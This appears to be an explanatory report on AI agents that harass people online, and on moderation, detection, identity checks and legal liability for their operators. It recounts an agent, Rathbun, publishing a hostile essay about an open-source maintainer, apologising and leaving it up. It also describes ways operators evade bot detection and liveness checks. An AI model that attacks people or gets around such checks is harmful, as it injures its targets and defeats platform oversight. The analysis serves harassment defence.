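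The first version of the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment. It then explained the problem directly, told a story or cited the community's rules, depending on the group. Many participants became defensive or found it condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" The researchers made the second version more casual and had it begin with a general question, such as what makes an online conversation productive.

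| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| People who accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

Some of the conversations were surprisingly open. People described loneliness, or growing up in families where anyone who didn't push back lost. Several promised to behave better.

Over the following month, neither version significantly affected how toxic people's comments were, how likely moderators were to remove another one, or how much people posted. This result is more convincing because people in the control group had also agreed to talk. But with 893 people spread over seven groups, the experiment could have missed a small improvement, such as the 6% that Twitter's prompts achieved.

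Foote and colleagues suggest that people who had good conversations with the chatbot may have rarely written toxic comments anyway. People with more toxic histories were indeed more likely to be hostile to it. People may also have meant what they said and then forgotten it in the next argument. The chatbots in persuasion experiments changed what people reported believing, which is easier than changing a habit.

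An agent would probably take part in such a conversation willingly and politely, but that would be even weaker evidence of reform. Rathbun, for example, apologised and still left its essay online. An agent might save a lesson from the conversation in its memory files, which could affect its later replies. However, other strangers could presumably make its behaviour worse in the same way.

### Warnings and bans in a simulation

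The closest thing to a test of moderation on agents is a simulation designed to model people. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) created 30 simulated users with different personalities and backgrounds. A language model without the usual safety training wrote their posts and comments over 50 rounds. The researchers ran five simulations without moderation, then repeated each with different kinds of moderation while keeping everything else the same.

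When a user wrote something that scored above 0.6 on Perspective API, the moderator either sent a message or counted the offence towards a ban. Messages were either the same for everyone or personalised in a tone that was stern, empathetic or chosen by the model. The table gives average changes across the runs, and the figures for bans are approximate.

| Moderation | Change in total toxicity | Content lost |
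|---|---|---|
| Same message for everyone | −2% | None |
| Personalised, stern | −2% | None |
| Personalised, empathetic | −3% | None |
| Personalised, any tone | −8% | None |
| Ban after more than 8 offences | −6% | 4% |
| Ban after more than 4 offences | −20% | 16% |
| Ban after more than 2 offences | −40% | 32% |
| Ban after more than 1 offence | −50% | 45% |

Fidone and colleagues conclude that personalised messages work better than generic ones, but the evidence is thin. The best kind of message reduced toxicity in four of the five runs, but only one of those reductions was statistically significant at the 5% level. The simulated moderator could also read each user's full personality profile, which no real moderator has.

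Bans reduced toxicity much more, though largely by reducing the amount of conversation. With the strictest ban, the average remaining post was only about a tenth less toxic than before. Much of the lost content was harmless, partly because removing a banned user's posts also removed the replies to them.

The researchers didn't check whether simulated users react to moderation as people do, and they estimate that about 7% of the posts and comments were unusable repetitions. The results are therefore weak evidence about people, but they are more relevant to agents, since the simulated users were language models. The simulation favoured warnings by placing each one directly in the user's memory, yet even the best kind reduced toxicity by only 8%. A model with ordinary safety training might respond better to warnings. The simulation also favoured bans, because no banned user came back under another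 name.

### Limits on posting

A posting limit, like the caps on Moltbook, works whether or not the author understands it, cares about it or even knows it exists.

A limit can also be high enough that most people never notice it. The Facebook users whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold wrote an average of 13 comments in the following week. An agent that runs every 30 minutes and comments once each time would write 336 in a week. A cap of ten comments a day would not affect the typical person and would cut the agent's output by almost 80%. It would frustrate some enthusiastic people, especially during a live event, so a forum might apply it only to new accounts.

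Daily comment limits do little against an agent that posts one well-aimed insult a day, and they work poorly if one operator can open many accounts. With a limit of ten comments per account, twenty accounts could still post 200 comments a day on the bakers' forum.

### Personal filters

People who are being harassed may not want to wait for the platform to act, and they may disagree with its rules about what should be removed. For *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026), a revised version of a 2019 workshop paper, Rahaman and Sen asked about 360 people to read 75 tweets each and say which they would want to filter out. Five people judged each tweet. All five agreed on only 18% of the tweets, and they split three to two on about 45%.

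The researchers trained a separate filter for each person on about 60 of that person's choices. For almost everyone, each filter predicted the person's other choices better than a single filter trained on everybody's choices. But some people wanted to hide nearly everything and others almost nothing, so an on-off switch for each person would also have done well. The best type of personal filter was more accurate than such a switch for 136 people, less accurate for 52 and equally accurate for 169. Most of the benefit may therefore come from letting people choose how much to see.

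A personal filter works the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the message, so it is useful against agents. But it doesn't stop other people from reading the abuse, and it can miss a pile-on of mild replies because it checks each message separately. Blocking is also limited, because a blocked agent's operator can continue from another account.

### Suggested replies

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a language model could help teenagers answer harassment in private messages. The model first picked a strategy, such as showing empathy, warning of consequences or pointing out hypocrisy, and then wrote one or two short messages in a teenager's style. In 100 cases, three raters compared the model's suggestions with what the teenagers had actually done, without knowing which was which. They found the suggestions more helpful about 80% of the time, but nearly always thought the teenagers'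 own replies sounded more natural.

That 80% is less impressive than it seems. The raters were young adults judging old conversations, and nobody sent the suggestions to a harasser. The raters also disagreed a good deal until they met to discuss their answers. More seriously, many of the 100 cases may not have been harassment. Human labellers had identified only 41 harassing messages, so the model must have supplied at least 59 of the cases. If only 18% of its flags were right in this set too, about half of the 100 were false alarms, and raters could easily prefer a calm, supportive reply when nobody was being harassed.

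Most of the strategies also depend on the harasser being able to feel sympathy, shame or fear of consequences. Replying to an agent mainly gives it more text to answer, and on X it may help the agent's posts spread. The raters seldom thought that ignoring the harasser would have been better, but they were judging conversations between people. Ignoring an agent seems more promising if it is there only briefly, as most on Moltbook seemed to be. It would help much less if the agent's operator had told it the teenager's name.

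## Identifying agents and holding operators responsible

Someone who gets abuse from an account that keeps coming back needs to know whether software is writing the messages and who set it up. Wording and timing can suggest that an account is automated, but they rarely point to its operator. The operator's identity matters more to a court than whether the account is automated, but platforms have mostly worked on detecting automation.

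### Reading the text

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people pairs of Reddit conversations on the same topic, one real and one written by Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o. Participants picked out the human conversation in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They would get the same result if they could tell the difference in 22% of cases and guessed in the rest. They were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama, which is barely better than guessing.

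The models had only a basic instruction to behave like Reddit users, with no personas. Participants also knew that one conversation in each pair was artificial. A reader on the bakers' forum gets no such warning and has no second thread for comparison, but can look through an account's history or ask it a question.

The people who did best mostly relied on style. Nearly half of them mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, and others noticed formality and politeness. These clues are little help in spotting a troll, because a persona file that makes the agent rude removes most of them.

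Software can do better than people on a fixed test, but *TRACE-Bot* (2026) argues that most existing detectors rely too heavily on wording or isolated features to separate accounts run by language models from real users. It proposes analysing text and behaviour together. Even a perfect text detector would only show whether a person or a model wrote the words, not which of them runs the account. It would flag a baker who uses a chatbot to translate her posts and miss an agent that reposts insults written by people.

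### Timing

In a study of Moltbook, Li measured how regularly accounts posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours give one above 1. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

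An agent that wakes on schedule but doesn't always post is only somewhat harder to identify with this method. If it posts at random on half of its wake-ups, its coefficient should be about 0.7, which puts it in the ambiguous middle group rather than among the humans. Only bursts of activity, such as a run of posts whenever a favourite topic comes up, would push it above 1.

On an ordinary social network, posting at regular intervals would look suspicious, but an operator can avoid this by adding random delays, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit. Li also had to exclude the 82% of Moltbook accounts that had posted fewer than five times. An account that somebody opens to insult one person and then abandons would usually be in that group.

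Operators also change how their accounts post. The four accounts that dominated Moltbook's early comments posted at 12-second intervals, and they almost disappeared after the site intervened. Other accounts then appeared that posted in batches less than a second apart or at three-second intervals.

### Coordination across accounts

Detectors of coordinated accounts look for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. Suppose two members of the bakers' forum each comment on 10 of its 1,000 threads. If they chose threads at random, they would share 0.1 threads on average, so sharing eight would look very suspicious. But a common interest in rye bread could also explain the overlap, so a detector has to use several signals, such as shared links, matching phrases and who reposts whom.

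AI swarms could avoid some of these signals, but a pile-on is harder to disguise than a persuasion campaign because the accounts must all target the same person, whatever they write. Real outrage looks similar, however. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts and that attackers could train swarms to imitate it.

They recommend that regulators require continuous monitoring for coordination, with public audits, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that platforms sell to advertisers. They also warn that governments could use such mandates to punish platforms selectively. Checking whether accounts are independent at least doesn't require a regulator to decide which opinions are true.

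### People posing as agents

On Moltbook, the problem is that people can pose as agents. Li estimated that people influenced 54.8% of the accounts he could classify, but this figure is uncertain, partly because he had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-run to check the labels against.

Moltbook tried to keep people out. According to *When Agents Talk*, an account had to solve a puzzle before posting, but a person could solve it by hand or with a language model and then post in bulk through the site's programming interface. Two spam campaigns peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. For a while, an unsecured database also let anyone post as any agent.

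Proving that no human was involved is harder than proving that one was. In Rathbun's case, the public record couldn't rule out a private order from the operator.

### Proof that a person is behind an account

Platforms can also ask for proof that a human is behind an account. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X introduced a "liveness check" in October 2026. When X's systems flag an account as possibly automated, X asks the user to record a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, the iPhone's face and fingerprint locks. X plans to add a check in which people wave a hand at the camera.

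Reddit announced a similar policy in March 2026. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* describes checks using Face ID and passkeys, which are login keys stored on a person's device. Accounts that fail may face restrictions.

Liveness checks establish only that a person was present at one moment, so an operator could pass the check and then let the agent write the posts. They also don't necessarily limit each person to one account. An operator might pass checks for twenty agents in an afternoon, but doing so for 200,000 accounts would be expensive, so the checks should work better against huge bot farms than against a small group of agents harassing one person. Because X and Reddit check only accounts they already suspect, an agent that behaves enough like a person won't be checked.

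World ID, which Reddit is considering, is meant to close part of this gap by scanning people's eyes and issuing each person only one credential. People could still lend or sell their credentials, but an operator would need a different person for each credential.

#### Privacy and anonymity

The main objection to these checks is that they collect sensitive information about people who have done nothing wrong. Facebook now offers a badge showing that an account belongs to a human, based on a selfie video. ZURB's *Your face is the new password reset* relays a complaint that Meta, Facebook's owner, keeps the video for up to 30 days and is vague about what happens to it. Many people also have good reasons to post under a pseudonym, such as hiding from the kind of harasser these checks are meant to stop.

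Reddit replies that it wants to know whether an account has a human behind it without learning who that person is. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the company prefers outside services that tell it only the result and never learn the person's username. It also promises that most users won't face a check. This reply answers much of the objection to passkeys, which needn't reveal a name. It is less convincing for government identity documents, which Reddit is also considering, because users would have to trust the outside service to protect those documents.

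The better a check protects anonymity, however, the less it helps a victim find the operator. If Reddit never learns who passed the check, it can't tell a court. A platform could keep names for use in legal disputes, but it would then hold a list that a hacker or a hostile government might want.

X's account-location display raises a similar conflict. Since November 2025, profiles have shown the country or region where an account is based, which X infers from the account's IP addresses. Social Media Today notes that users can choose to show a region instead of a country but can't turn the display off. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that X exposes this information without meaningful consent and endangers people who rely on anonymity for their safety. Showing only a region reduces the danger to dissidents but may still reveal more than they want.

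The display can also easily show the wrong location. Fortune (2025) found that the American author Hank Green's account appeared to be based in Japan, and said that travel and VPNs, which route traffic through other countries, could cause errors. Axios (2025) reports that soon after launch, X stopped showing the country where an account was created because the data was unreliable for older accounts. For an agent on a rented server, the display might show the server's location. The display could expose an account posing as a local campaigner if its operator was careless, but it would not identify the operator.

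### What platforms require of automated accounts

X's rules for developers would make it very difficult to troll with an automated account if operators followed them. The account must carry an "Automated" label, name its operator in its profile and link to a human-managed account. It may reply only to people who engaged with it first, once per interaction, and must stop when someone asks. Operators also need X's approval before they post AI-written replies.

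The rules also ban automation outside X's official programming interface, but a dishonest operator would probably use it anyway. An agent that controls an ordinary web browser can post much as a person does, so X has to detect it. In February 2026, X blocked unsolicited automated replies through the official interface for most developers. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that enterprise customers and public services are exempt and that ordinary automated posts can continue. In July, X announced that it had removed 42,000 accounts for automating replies with chatbots, according to Search Engine Journal.

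X still allows some agents. In August it began letting brands build their own response agents (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). In November it was testing labels that its software would attach to individual posts, showing whether and how the author had used AI. Users would be able to dispute labels on their posts, and X hopes to use their feedback to improve the system (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). False positives are the obvious risk, especially for people who use AI only to tidy up their writing.

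Reddit marks automated accounts with an "[App]" label on their profiles and encourages people to keep automation separate from their personal accounts. It removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees them. Reddit leaves each community to set its own rules on AI-written text, so a person who pastes in a chatbot's insults isn't breaking the automation rule, though the insults may break other rules.

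Facebook's badge marks humans instead of software. This may be more practical, because a malicious operator won't volunteer for a bot label, but it works only if enough people get the badge that lacking one suggests an account is automated. At present, an account may lack the badge because its owner doesn't want to send Meta a video.

GitHub's terms of service allow "machine accounts" if a human sets up the account, accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what it does. That rule is sensible for a case like Rathbun's, but GitHub requires a working email address rather than a public name, so the target can't use the rule to identify the person responsible.

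### Duties to disclose and to moderate

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until December 2 to comply with the marking requirement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

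Article 50 of the EU AI Act is hard to apply to a hobbyist's agent. The provider must ensure that people are told they are talking to AI, but it isn't clear who the provider is when someone combines free software with a company's model and writes their own persona file. The Act's duties for users of AI systems don't cover people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The duty to disclose AI-written text applies only to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, so it doesn't cover an insult about someone's hobby.

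The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content and to explain decisions to remove posts, but it does not impose a general duty to monitor everything. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under this law, partly because anyone could pay for the blue checkmark that users took as a sign of a verified identity.

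Britain's Online Safety Act deals with bots more directly. Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including criminal harassment. When a bot posts something whose legality depends on intent, the platform has to consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. A moderator can therefore act without finding the operator first, but it remains unclear what to assume about an operator who may not have known about the post.

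The United States has no general federal law requiring bots to identify themselves. California's 2019 law forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots used in trade and commerce. Neither law covers a bot used to harass people with no commercial or electoral purpose. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American platforms from liability for what their users post, so victims will usually have to bring claims against the operator.

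### Why intent is a poor fit

Many harassment laws assume that the person who sent a message had a purpose in sending it. This assumption holds when an operator names a victim for an agent to target. In 2025, James Florence, a Massachusetts man, agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking. Among other things, he had set up chatbots to impersonate a professor and invite strangers to her home. He had given the chatbots her personal details, which made his purpose clear.

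It works much less well for an operator who writes "have strong opinions", tells the agent to blog and stops reading. The software did the targeting, and software can't have criminal intent. The legal tests differ in how much they ask about the operator's state of mind:

| Law | What a prosecutor or claimant must show about the operator |
|---|---|
| US federal cyberstalking | Intent to harass, intimidate or injure, with at least two acts |
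| US prosecutions for threats | Awareness of a substantial risk that the target would see a threat of violence |
| UK false communications offence | Knowledge that the message was false, and intent to cause harm |
| UK Protection from Harassment Act | That the operator knew or ought to have known that repeated conduct amounted to harassment |
| US defamation of a private person | Usually, a lack of reasonable care about whether the statement was true |
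| US defamation of a public figure | Knowledge that the statement was false, or serious doubts about it |

The operator's account of the matplotlib case, if true, would defeat most charges that require intent. The British harassment test fits better because it covers people who "ought to have known" that their conduct was harassment, judged by what a reasonable person with the same information would think. An operator who never reads the agent's posts has very little information, and it would be perverse for the law to protect them for that reason. But they can no longer claim ignorance once the agent reports complaints to them. Under that test, what the operator did after those reports could matter more than the original persona file, although a single essay might still not count as repeated conduct.

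### Negligence and defamation

A negligence claim would not require proof of intent. The claimant would argue that a reasonable person wouldn't let an agent publish essays about strangers without supervision, and that this carelessness caused harm. Foreseeability would be a central issue. In early 2026 an operator could plausibly have said that nobody expected a coding agent to research a maintainer's life, but that defense is harder to make after the publicity over Rathbun. The type of harm is a larger obstacle, because American courts rarely award damages in negligence for hurt feelings or a damaged reputation alone.

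Defamation law seems more promising because it exists to protect reputations. The claimant has to identify a false statement of fact. Calling a maintainer's project "his little fiefdom" is probably opinion, but an invented detail presented as fact might qualify. If the claimant is a private person, the court would ask whether the operator took reasonable care, and publishing unread text from a model known to make things up looks careless. If the claimant is a public figure, an operator who never read the essay could argue that he had no doubts about its truth. Leaving it online after learning that it was false would weaken that defence.

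No court appears to have ruled on a case in which an individual's agent attacked someone unprompted. The nearest cases involve companies and their chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, to stop spreading a false claim about a campaign group's funding, which Grok's account on X had posted.

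*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The operator of an agent like Rathbun would have trouble relying on that decision, because Rathbun's essay was public, many readers seem to have believed it, and the agent, not a user, published it.

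The cases suggest that blaming the AI is a weak defence for whoever releases a system to the public. They are less helpful on what supervision a hobbyist owes to strangers, and in every case the claimant could name the defendant.

### Why no single company can stop an agent

When an operator switches between several companies' models, as Rathbun's did, each company may see enough in a single request to refuse to write one nasty essay. But it won't see requests sent to the others, which might include research on the target or earlier insults. If it closes the operator's account, the operator can switch to another company. If the operator runs a model on their own computer, no company can refuse the requests.

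The agent software OpenClaw is open source, so its developers can improve the default settings but can't switch off a copy on someone's machine. A platform can delete an agent's posts and ban its account, which is the most direct remedy because people see the abuse there. But the agent can then return under another name or move to a different site, with its memory and instructions intact.

The evidence is just as scattered. The platform has the posts and the internet addresses, a model company may have payment details and some of the prompts, and the full logs are on the operator's computer. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order companies to hand over their records. Many courts first require evidence that the claim is sound, so that people can't use a weak lawsuit to expose an anonymous critic. This takes money and time, and the records may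 disappear before it's done. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete Rathbun's account, to keep a public record. He also found clues to the operator's location but decided not to publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

An operator can make himself much harder to find by running a downloaded model at home and connecting to the bakers' forum through a VPN. The forum's records then lead to the VPN company, which may be in another country and may not have kept any logs.
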